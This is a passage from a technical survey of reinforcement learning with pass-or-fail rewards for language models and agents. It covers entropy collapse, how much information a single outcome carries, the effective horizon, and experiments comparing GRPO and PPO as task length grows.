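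Learning also slows as the policy nears certainty, and larger batches don't fix this because the average gradient shrinks. For a choice that fully decides the result, the average gradient is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing correctly. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, going from 90% to 99% takes about 95 updates, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 905. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, in which entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so a policy with very little entropy can only change slowly.

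This slowdown matters a great deal on a long task that allows no mistakes. A 99% success rate over 100 steps requires each step to be right 99.99% of the time. Once success is common, the error rate at each step falls roughly as one over the number of updates. The 100-step task therefore needs about 10,000 updates to reach 99% success, while a single-step task needs about 100.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts the slowdown for a while because it enlarges updates when failures are rare. Eventually, most groups contain no failures and contribute nothing to the updates, so progress slows again.

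### Randomness added on purpose

Trainers sometimes add randomness deliberately, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. An entropy bonus adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective. For a single choice with effect δ, the best log-odds are then δ/λ. An effect of 0.02 with λ = 0.01 gives log-odds of 2, so the ideal policy picks the better option only 88% of the time. At λ = 0.05 it does so 60% of the time. If the choice has no effect, the bonus pulls it back to exactly 50:50. (Language-model trainers usually average the entropy over all tokens, so their values of λ aren't directly comparable.)

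Entropy bonuses have a mixed record. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 51.6% without a bonus, 51.7% with λ = 0.01 and 47.2% with λ = 0.05. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a bonus kept entropy higher, but entropy spiked after 1,500 training steps.

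Sampling temperature changes how random the attempts are without changing the parameters. The sampler divides all the logits by the temperature T before it computes probabilities. If there are two options and one has a 90% chance at T = 1, it has an 86% chance at T = 1.2. In the limit as T approaches 0, the sampler always picks the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding. A policy that acts randomly during training can therefore be run deterministically afterwards.

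Wang and colleagues found that entropy declined steadily during GRPO training at every temperature they tried, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a higher temperature only delays the decline. When Wang and colleagues added attempts sampled at high temperature, the successful ones raised entropy and the failed ones lowered it. Their method adds a small number of successful attempts, sampled at a higher temperature when entropy is below a target and at a lower temperature when it is above. The method raised the same model's average score to 54.8%. Performance was best at an intermediate level of entropy.

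### Falling entropy in language models

Without measures of this kind, language models quickly become more certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training in every run that did nothing to prevent it. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, they trained eleven open models from four families, with no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual improvement.

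Cui and colleagues fit the relation between performance R and entropy H with the curve

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants for each case. When entropy reaches 0, the curve predicts a maximum performance of b − a. On this reading, a model trades entropy for performance and stops improving when it has none left.

The fall in entropy follows from how the updates relate to the current probabilities. For a policy with a separate logit for every action in every situation, Zhang and colleagues state that a small update changes entropy by approximately the negative of the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when updates favor likelier actions and rises when they favor rarer ones. For example, if a policy chooses between two options with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a success makes it more certain if it took the first option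 and less certain if it took the second.

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Much of the fall in entropy may therefore be ordinary learning, since a competent starting model already prefers good actions. But some of it has other causes. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to continued training on tokens in successful answers that the model already predicts with high probability. When that team excluded those tokens from training, entropy rose in all three models they tested.

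PPO's limits on how far a probability may move also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed, using random rewards that contain no information about the task, that the lower limit tended to increase entropy and the upper limit to decrease it. The upper limit is especially restrictive for rare actions. A limit of 1.2 times the old probability lets a 1% option rise only to 1.2%, while an 80% option can rise to 96%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that a variant called Clip-Higher raises this limit so that rare successful tokens can gain more. When *Reasoning with Exploration* removed Clip-Higher from training, entropy dropped to 0.03. For comparison, a choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms, which these papers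 use.

Preventing the fall in entropy can improve results. Cui and colleagues developed KL-Cov, which penalizes only the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The method's documentation, verl's *Recipe* (2025), reports that when entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

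However, higher entropy does not reliably indicate a better model. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding, compared with 77% for the best method. In a run with Clip-Cov, a relative of KL-Cov from the same team, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 as answers grew to the maximum length.

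Lowering entropy can raise scores even when the training provides no information about which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for being confident. Scores rose for about 20 steps, mostly because the models followed instructions better, and then declined, in some cases to below their starting level. The curve fitted by Cui and colleagues therefore describes a correlation in one kind of training and doesn't show that lowering entropy causes the improvement.

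Models also become more certain in their wrong answers. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that failed answers had higher average entropy than successful ones, but that their entropy fell much faster during the early period of rapid improvement. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied critical tokens, defined as positions where the model was most uncertain and training had noticeably changed its probabilities. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6, equivalent to five equally likely options. It fell faster in wrong answers than in correct ones and ended lower.

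This misplaced confidence can still arise with a pass-or-fail reward. On problems where the agent always fails, GRPO makes no update, so confidence learned on other problems can carry over uncorrected. On problems with mixed results, penalizing a token shifts some of its probability to the other tokens roughly in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely one gains the most, and it may also be wrong.

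Most of these measurements come from models that write a single answer to a mathematics problem. At least one similar case involves an agent that takes several turns. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

### Random choices and inconsistent results

An agent can have low entropy in each choice and still get inconsistent results. On the no-mistakes task with p = 0.99, each choice has an entropy of only 0.056, but the agent passes 100 steps in 37% of its attempts. Conversely, an agent that has learned the left-right problem can choose at random, with even odds, at two of its three steps and still pass every time. Small entropies also add up over a long answer. An average of 0.03 per token comes to 300 over 10,000 tokens, so two attempts would almost never be identical.

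*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertainty at one point in an answer affects the final result. The researchers took correct and incorrect answers from two base models, cut each one off just before a passage where the model was either confident or uncertain, and generated 64 new continuations. With the larger model, continuations of correct answers succeeded 63% of the time from the confident points and 42% from the uncertain ones. For incorrect answers, the figures were 3% and 16%. Successes that passed through an uncertain point were therefore harder to repeat, while confident failures nearly always recurred. The experiment covered only 20 problems per model. Because these were base models, the pattern was there before any of the training discussed here.

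*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of inconsistency, splits a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For coding agents, the paper calculates it from the unit tests that each attempt passes. If an agent passes a certain test in a fraction p of its attempts, the mean squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence for that test is p. A higher incoherence therefore does not mean a worse agent, since an agent that passes the test 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that never passes it has an incoherence of 0.

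Hägele and colleagues evaluated Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the team also compared attempts at the same task. Errors were considerably less consistent in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, although average scores were similar. This rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because an agent may take more actions after something has already gone wrong. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear.

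None of this shows that reinforcement learning causes the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues tested finished models, did not compare them before and after such training, and write that they did not investigate the mechanism. One of their experiments shows that inconsistency can grow without a pass-or-fail reward. They trained small models purely by imitation to predict each step of a program that minimizes a mathematical function. When these models continued from their own predictions, the share of error due to variance rose as the sequence got longer.

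## Theory: how much one pass-or-fail result can teach

The noise calculations so far apply to policy gradients. Information theory limits every learning algorithm, because none can extract more information from a result than the result contains. This limit is very low for long tasks, but how much it slows learning depends on how much the agent still has to learn.

### Bits per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes a task with probability p, each result carries on average at most

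H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is the entropy of the result, with logarithms to base 2. It is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that passes 99% of its attempts also gets at most 0.08 bits from each.

The agent gets less information than this if the result depends partly on luck. If a faulty test passes half of all attempts whatever the agent does, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the result contains no information about how to act. *Policy Information Capacity* proposes a measure of task difficulty that accounts for this. It uses the mutual information between a policy's parameters and the reward, which is the entropy of the reward minus the entropy that remains once the policy is known.

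Toby Ord compared pass-or-fail training with language-model pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token of an existing text and is then shown the correct one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would still get about 11 bits per token. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, because a partly trained model can already predict much of the text.

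A pass-or-fail result after 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at the hardest tasks agents can manage takes about a million output tokens, which makes the ratio 3 million. Both figures assume a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the information per token is 12 times lower.

Longer tasks therefore yield less information per step for two reasons if they are also harder. On the no-mistakes task with p = 0.9 per step, an attempt at 10 steps yields up to 0.93 bits, or 0.09 per step. An attempt at 100 steps yields up to 0.0004 bits, or 0.000004 per step. The information per step falls by a factor of 10 because the task is longer, and by a further factor of about 2,000 because success is rarer.

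Attempts may also get longer as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute yields only ten times as many pass-or-fail results.

### Objections to the comparison

H(p) already accounts for the large amount of information in a rare success. When an agent that passes once in 100 attempts succeeds, the result carries log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and a one-in-a-million success carries 20. But at a 1% pass rate, successes contribute only 0.066 bits per attempt on average, and failures contribute 0.014. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each therefore yield about 8 bits from a million tokens. The information in a rare success is a reason to give it a large update, as GRPO does, but it does not raise the limit.

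*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task without their rewards, so k attempts at a problem provide at most k times H(p) bits. This limit applies even when the model learns to imitate a successful attempt token by token, because the model wrote those tokens itself.

This limit applies when a model writes an answer on its own. An agent also receives information from its environment, such as the output of a script, which the limit on the reward does not cover. Policy-gradient training uses this information only indirectly, because it adjusts the agent's actions and does not train the model to predict the environment's responses. A method that also learned from those responses could get far more than one bit from an episode.

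A stronger objection is that bits differ in value. Ord himself points out that success or failure nearly always matters to the task, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of hasty comments, has little value. Morris and colleagues add that rewards separate useful features of an attempt from useless ones. Useful features are more common among successes, so over fresh attempts their correlations with reward add up, while those of useless features cancel out. A model that imitates a written solution has no reward to separate the two, so it has to learn the irrelevant details as well.

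As in the left-right problem, this cancellation can take a great many episodes, so even a reward that is fully relevant to the goal can give a very noisy gradient.

How much the low limit matters also depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a task requires an unfamiliar ten-digit number, which contains 33 bits. One reading of a text that includes the number supplies all 33, while an agent that has to guess succeeds once in ten billion attempts. Now suppose the model already knows two ways of tackling a type of problem, one of which works 70% of the time and the other 30%. It only needs to learn one bit, which is which method works better, and a few dozen attempts are usually enough.

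These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. A pass-or-fail reward is a very inefficient way to teach a model facts or skills it lacks, but it can efficiently teach the model to choose better among things it can already do. Ord similarly hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds despite the shortage of information because the shortage limits the breadth of what models learn, not their depth on the tasks they train on. He also notes that graded rewards could raise the limit on information, though perhaps only by a few useful bits per episode.

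### Testing the argument with very small updates

If rewards supply few bits of information, a model should need few trainable parameters to store them. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this prediction in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix, and trains only those thin matrices. Their width is called the rank. At rank 1, the lowest possible, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters.

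Thinking Machines trained this model on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, trying a range of learning rates for each rank. Even rank-1 adapters matched the peak performance of training all the weights, within the noise in the results. In supervised training on larger datasets, however, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. *Tina* reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained with LoRA, were competitive with other reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model.

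These results fit the prediction, but the test was easy. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had almost ten parameters per bit, so it had ample room to store them all.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. They replaced the trainable matrices with a few numbers that control fixed random changes to the weights, and shared those numbers across the whole model. Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters, or 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

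The training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 results. At these pass rates, the results could provide at most tens of thousands of bits. The 13 parameters can store only 208 bits, so the improvement needed very little information beyond what was already in the frozen model. Most of the information in the rewards was unnecessary or served only to average out noise. This supports the view that a pretrained model needs only a small change. It also means that a shortage of bits probably didn't limit the speed of learning here.

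Part of the gain may have been superficial. Morris and colleagues also report an evaluation in which the same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, so some of the rise from 76% could come from things like answer format. They add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed more parameters for the same task. A second experiment, with training on harder problems, is more convincing. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trainable. None of these experiments involved agents on long tasks, and such agents may have more to learn.

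### How many attempts a task needs

Counting bits gives only a lower limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence of choices is correct. The sequence contains 20 bits, but the number of attempts needed to find it depends on the feedback and on where the agent starts:

| Feedback after each attempt | Starting policy | Attempts to find the sequence |
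|---|---|---|
| Which choices were right | Random | 1 |
| How many choices were right | Random | At most 20 |
| Whether all 20 were right | Random | About 524,000 for an even chance |
| Whether all 20 were right | 90% right at each choice | About 8 on average |

If the reward is a count of right choices, the agent can change one choice at a time and see whether the count goes up or down. A failure under a pass-or-fail reward, however, rules out only one of about a million sequences. Twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the right sequence if each halved the remaining possibilities, but each attempt tests only one sequence.

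Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a worst-case result for tasks without randomness. If an episode has T steps with A possible actions at each, about Aᵀ/2 attempts give an even chance of finding the best policy on any such task. For every algorithm, some task needs almost that many.

### When the result is a sum

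Several theorems nevertheless show that learning from outcomes alone requires only a polynomial factor (a fixed power of T) more data than learning from feedback on every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each record contains the situations, the actions and the total reward, but not the individual step rewards that add up to it.

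Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fills these estimates into the data and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of order

T^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded episodes, N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted probability of failure and C measures coverage. To find C, take each action in each situation, divide how often the target policy takes it by how often it occurs in the data, and use the largest ratio. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy thus grows as T³ if C stays constant.

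Errors in the step rewards could cancel within an episode, with one step rated too high and another too low. But many recorded episodes reach the same situation from different beginnings and continue to different ends. Large errors in the estimates for the beginnings could not cancel against all of these ends, so the totals would not match. Matching the totals therefore keeps the errors small both before and after the situation, as long as the data covers it well.

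Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from totals takes on the order of T⁴ episodes for a fixed error in the total, if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. This power of T is exact, apart from logarithmic factors. The known lower bound with feedback on every step is T³. The extra factor of T is unavoidable even in a task with two actions, no randomness and good coverage, so it comes entirely from adding the step rewards together.

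Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the polynomial result to agents that collect their own data. They also describe a two-step task where the number of episodes needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions that describe the rewards. With step rewards, it grows only as d². So when coverage is poor, combining two rewards into one total can greatly increase the number of episodes needed, even on a short task.

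### When every step must succeed

The polynomial results don't hold when the outcome requires every step to succeed. Ren and Xie prove that learning from recorded episodes can then require on the order of 2ᵀ episodes, even when nothing in the task is random and C is at most 2. For the 20-choice task, their bound means an algorithm needs at least 262,000 episodes to guarantee an average success rate above 87.5%.

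This doesn't contradict the polynomial results, because the outcome is now a product of step results, not a sum. Assigning the whole reward to the last step turns it into a sum, but the state at that step must then include whether all the earlier choices were right. A random policy makes every choice correctly about once in a million attempts, while the best policy does so every time, so C is about a million. The number of attempts needed is still exponential, but this now appears as poor coverage.

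Language models that choose one token at a time generally have this problem, because the situation is the whole text so far, which rarely recurs. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single actions is then practically the same as coverage of whole episodes. If the target policy keeps the starting model's successes in their original proportions and drops its failures, C is at most 1 divided by the starting pass rate. That bound is 100 for a model that passes 1% of attempts and about 37,600 for the 100-step no-mistakes task at p = 0.9.

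Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information. That conclusion is reasonable where their assumptions hold, but a language-model agent that rarely succeeds has poor coverage, so the theorem guarantees little. Their method also estimates hidden step rewards from totals, which PPO and GRPO don't do, so even a favorable bound doesn't show that those algorithms would learn quickly.

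### The effective horizon

Most tasks are easier than the worst case, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure of how much easier. They start from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which decides on one action at a time:

1. From the current step, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, finish the episode at random, and repeat this m times.
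3. Find the sequence with the highest average reward and fix its first action.
4. Move to the next step and start again.

This takes T²Aᵏm environment steps, or T²Aʰ with h = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest h that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It combines how far the agent must plan ahead with how many random attempts it needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

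The effective horizon can be much shorter than the episode. In the coin-flip task, where one of 200 choices decides the result, GORP needs to look only one action ahead and finish the episode once, so the effective horizon is 1. The effective horizon is also short when every right action earns a point, even if the agent receives the total only at the end, because a right action raises the average total whatever happens later. A long delay before the reward therefore does not by itself make a task hard for GORP. The 20-choice task is hard because a right first choice raises the chance of success from zero to only one in 524,000, so its effective horizon is close to 20.

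A better starting policy shortens the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues allow GORP to finish episodes with a pretrained policy instead of a random one. If that policy gets each of the 20 choices right 90% of the time, an attempt with the right first choice succeeds 13.5% of the time, and a few dozen attempts are enough to identify that choice. This is why a pretrained model can learn from pass-or-fail rewards on tasks that a random policy would have almost no chance of solving.

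To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every situation in 155 games and grid worlds of 10 to 200 steps and trained PPO on each. PPO found the best policy in 95 of them. In those 95, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in fewer than 1.5 million environment steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps.

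The measure was less accurate at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO. For DQN, another common algorithm, it was 0.35, while an older measure reached 0.70. The tests also covered only environments without randomness. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the theory to environments with randomness and to neural networks that generalize between situations.

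Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete map of the environment, which is impossible to obtain for a coding agent. The original theory also leaves out generalization, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. A language model that learns to run the tests before declaring a job finished can use that habit in thousands of repositories, so it may need far fewer attempts than one would estimate by treating each task separately.

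## Experiments that vary the length of the task

Experiments that vary the length of a task find both kinds of growth that the theory predicts. Growth is roughly linear when a longer horizon only spreads credit over more irrelevant actions, and exponential when it adds subproblems that must all be solved. Length also affects whether a critic is worth using, because GRPO usually needs larger batches to match PPO on longer tasks.

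### The same task with a longer credit window

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon without changing the task. At each step, the agent receives an image of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset, names the digit, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The next image is random, so no answer affects any later reward.

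The training algorithm nevertheless credits each reward to earlier answers too, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γ for every step back. The horizon h sets this factor:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

With h = 1, γ is 0 and a reward counts only towards the answer that earned it. With h = 256, γ is 0.992, so every answer also gets credit for many later rewards that it had no effect on. The images, the network and the difficulty of the task stay the same, so the experiment isolates one cause of slow learning, the noise from misplaced credit.

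For a simple policy gradient, Hilton and colleagues derive that the variance is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the part that belongs to the task itself and Π comes from the misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term is zero, and for large h the total is close to a straight line. A proportionally larger batch can offset the extra variance, so the number of answers the agent needs should also follow a straight line that does not start at zero.

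In experiments with horizons from 1 to 256, the number of answers needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a straight line in h, as the coin-flip task also predicts. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as h increased, which Hilton and colleagues suspect was due to poorly tuned settings.

The study mainly examined how the best network size N grows with the compute budget C. The relation is a power law, N = aCᵇ, and the horizon h mostly changed the coefficient a, not the exponent b. Once h is large, doubling it doubles the compute at which a given network size is best. If b is 0.75, making the horizon 16 times as long therefore reduces the best network size for a fixed budget to one-eighth.

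The evidence about the exponent is weaker. The exponent measured on the digit task was between 0.66 and 0.80, and it fell somewhat at longer horizons. The values measured at those horizons are probably too low, because the larger networks had not trained long enough to reach their most efficient point.

Hilton and colleagues suggest that horizon might also explain large differences between unrelated tasks. A given network size became the efficient choice only after about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. The two tasks differ in much more than the delay before rewards, so this explanation is only a conjecture.

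### Control tasks with 5, 25 and 200 actions

Wei and colleagues set the episode length to 5, 25 or 200 actions in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and balances it with a single motor. In HalfCheetah, it controls six joints of a running figure. The researchers averaged the usual per-step rewards over the episode, scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, and withheld it until the end.

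This score is graded, so the design avoids the exponential problem of the no-mistakes task, but lengthening the task also changes what the agent has to learn. In HalfCheetah, 5 actions last a quarter of a second and 200 last ten seconds, which is long enough that the agent needs a stable way of running.

To measure noise, the team saved policies during training and ran about two million episodes with each one, which gave a nearly exact gradient. They then compared the estimates from ordinary batches with it. GRPO's noise scale increased with length in both tasks:

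| Actions per episode | Noise scale, Pendulum | Noise scale, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When the task length increased 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale grew 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. Most of this growth came between 5 and 25 actions, so the noise scale did not grow in proportion to task length. In Pendulum, it rose only 19% between 25 and 200 actions, partly because the squared magnitude of the average gradient grew more than fivefold, which offset much of the added variance.

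The overall increase is more reliable than the shape of the curve. Each figure comes from policies in three training runs, with one random seed per run. The Pendulum policies were also trained with different batch sizes for the three lengths: 16, 64 and 1,024 episodes. With large batches, the agent learned the short versions so quickly that its gradient soon approached zero, which raises the noise scale regardless of the task's length.

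At the same number of actions, HalfCheetah's noise scale was between 4 and 11 times Pendulum's, so length isn't the only factor. HalfCheetah has more joints to control, but its physics and rewards also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### When GRPO catches up with a critic

Wei and colleagues then trained agents with PPO and GRPO to find out when a critic helps. Both methods used the same objective and the same number of episodes per update, so they differed mainly in how they calculated advantages. The researchers tested PPO with α set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. At α = 0.1, the final result has a weight of only about 0.00005 at the first step of a long episode, so the advantage there depends almost entirely on the critic.

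Every agent received 5,000 updates, with five random seeds per setting. One method led at a given batch size if its average score was ahead by more than two standard errors. The table gives the smallest tested batch from which GRPO led or tied at every larger size:

| Task | Actions | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 |
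| Pendulum | 25 | Leads from 256 | Leads from 1,024 | Leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | Leads at 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | Leads from 4,096 | Ties at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Ties from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

A critic reduces noise, which helps most in small batches, but it also adds bias, which larger batches don't remove. GRPO therefore gains more than methods with a critic from each increase in batch size.

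The cosine approximation from the theory of gradient noise gives the batch size where the two are equally accurate:

B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

Here c is the cosine between a method's average estimate and the true gradient, ν is the method's noise scale, and the subscripts stand for PPO and GRPO. In the earlier example, PPO has a cosine of 0.8 and a noise scale of 20, and GRPO has a cosine of 1 and a noise scale of 199, so B* is about 300. If a longer task multiplies both noise scales by ten and leaves the cosines unchanged, B* rises to about 3,000.

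The formula also explains the ties. If a better critic, used lightly, has a cosine of 0.98 and a noise scale of 100, B* is about 2,300. Above B*, GRPO's expected cosine is at most 0.02 higher, which may be too small a difference to affect the final score.

Measurements in HalfCheetah support this account. Between updates 500 and 5,000, PPO's average estimate was always further from the true gradient than GRPO's, and at α = 0.1 the gap widened during training. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic usually reduced noise. The approximation, with c and ν measured only at the largest batch, predicted the cosines at smaller batches with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

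However, GRPO's noise alone does not explain the batch size at which it took the lead. In Pendulum, the batch GRPO needed to outperform α = 0.1 grew 256-fold between 25 and 200 actions, while its measured noise scale barely changed. The formula also depends on the critic's noise and bias, and a training score reflects thousands of updates rather than one gradient. The largest batch tested was 65,536, so GRPO's lead there rests on a single batch size.

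Much of the critic's benefit in these tasks seems to come from using it as a baseline. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the α = 1.5 version at every batch size.

But the critic's input included the reward the agent had accumulated so far, which a pass-or-fail task cannot provide. That reward is part of the final score, so subtracting it can keep later actions from receiving credit for earlier ones. A coding agent whose tests run once at the end has no running score, so its critic must estimate progress from the files and commands alone. These tasks may therefore make critics look more useful than they are under a pass-or-fail reward.

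### Mathematics and terminal agents

Of more than 1,200 training runs in the study, 96 used language models. In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote single answers of up to 4,096 tokens and received a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. With 4 episodes per update, the best PPO version averaged 43.0% on five tests and GRPO averaged 40.3%. With 4,096 episodes, they averaged 48.2% and 48.1%. PPO with α = 0.1 reached only 46.9%, which fits the prediction that relying heavily on a critic hurts performance when batches are large.

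The longer task was work at a computer's command line. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens to complete an assignment, and its attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns. Hidden tests then checked the final state of the computer. After 200 updates, Wei and colleagues evaluated each agent on two sets of unfamiliar tasks, where the starting model averaged 18.0%:

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
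|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO performed best at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. With α = 0.5 and 128 episodes per update, PPO did about as well as GRPO with 512. It used 25,600 episodes and an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 102,400 episodes and 342 GPU-hours for GRPO. PPO's estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of earlier critic training that all the PPO runs shared. Including all of it brings the total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

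At 2,048 episodes per update, GRPO instead matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute, because it had no critic to train. A critic therefore saves compute here when training is limited to small batches. The estimates leave out the processors that run the agents' commands, whose cost grows with the number of episodes, so the real saving from small batches may be larger.

Each method had only one training run at each batch size. The margins of error come from evaluating the same trained agent eight times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points in all four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

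The critic also received the grading tests and the computer's intended final state, which were hidden from the agent. In mathematics, taking away the critic's reference answer and solution changed accuracy on held-out problems by at most 0.9 points at any batch size tested. Wei and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for terminal agents, where judging a half-finished job without the tests could be much harder.

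PPO's batches were also more varied. Its 128 episodes covered 128 tasks, while GRPO's covered only 8 because it made 16 attempts at each. In mathematics, changing GRPO's group size had little effect on the accuracy of its gradient, but this has not been measured for the terminal tasks.

None of the language-model runs isolates the effect of length, because the terminal agents also differ from the mathematics models in starting model, data, training procedure and kind of task. The comparison of batch sizes is also imprecise because the tested sizes were a factor of four apart. Against α = 0.5, GRPO caught up at a batch size of between 256 and 1,024 episodes in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in the terminal tasks, and these ranges overlap. Against α = 1.5, GRPO caught up between 64 and 256 episodes in mathematics, so the ranges do not overlap.

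### Adding subproblems that must all be solved

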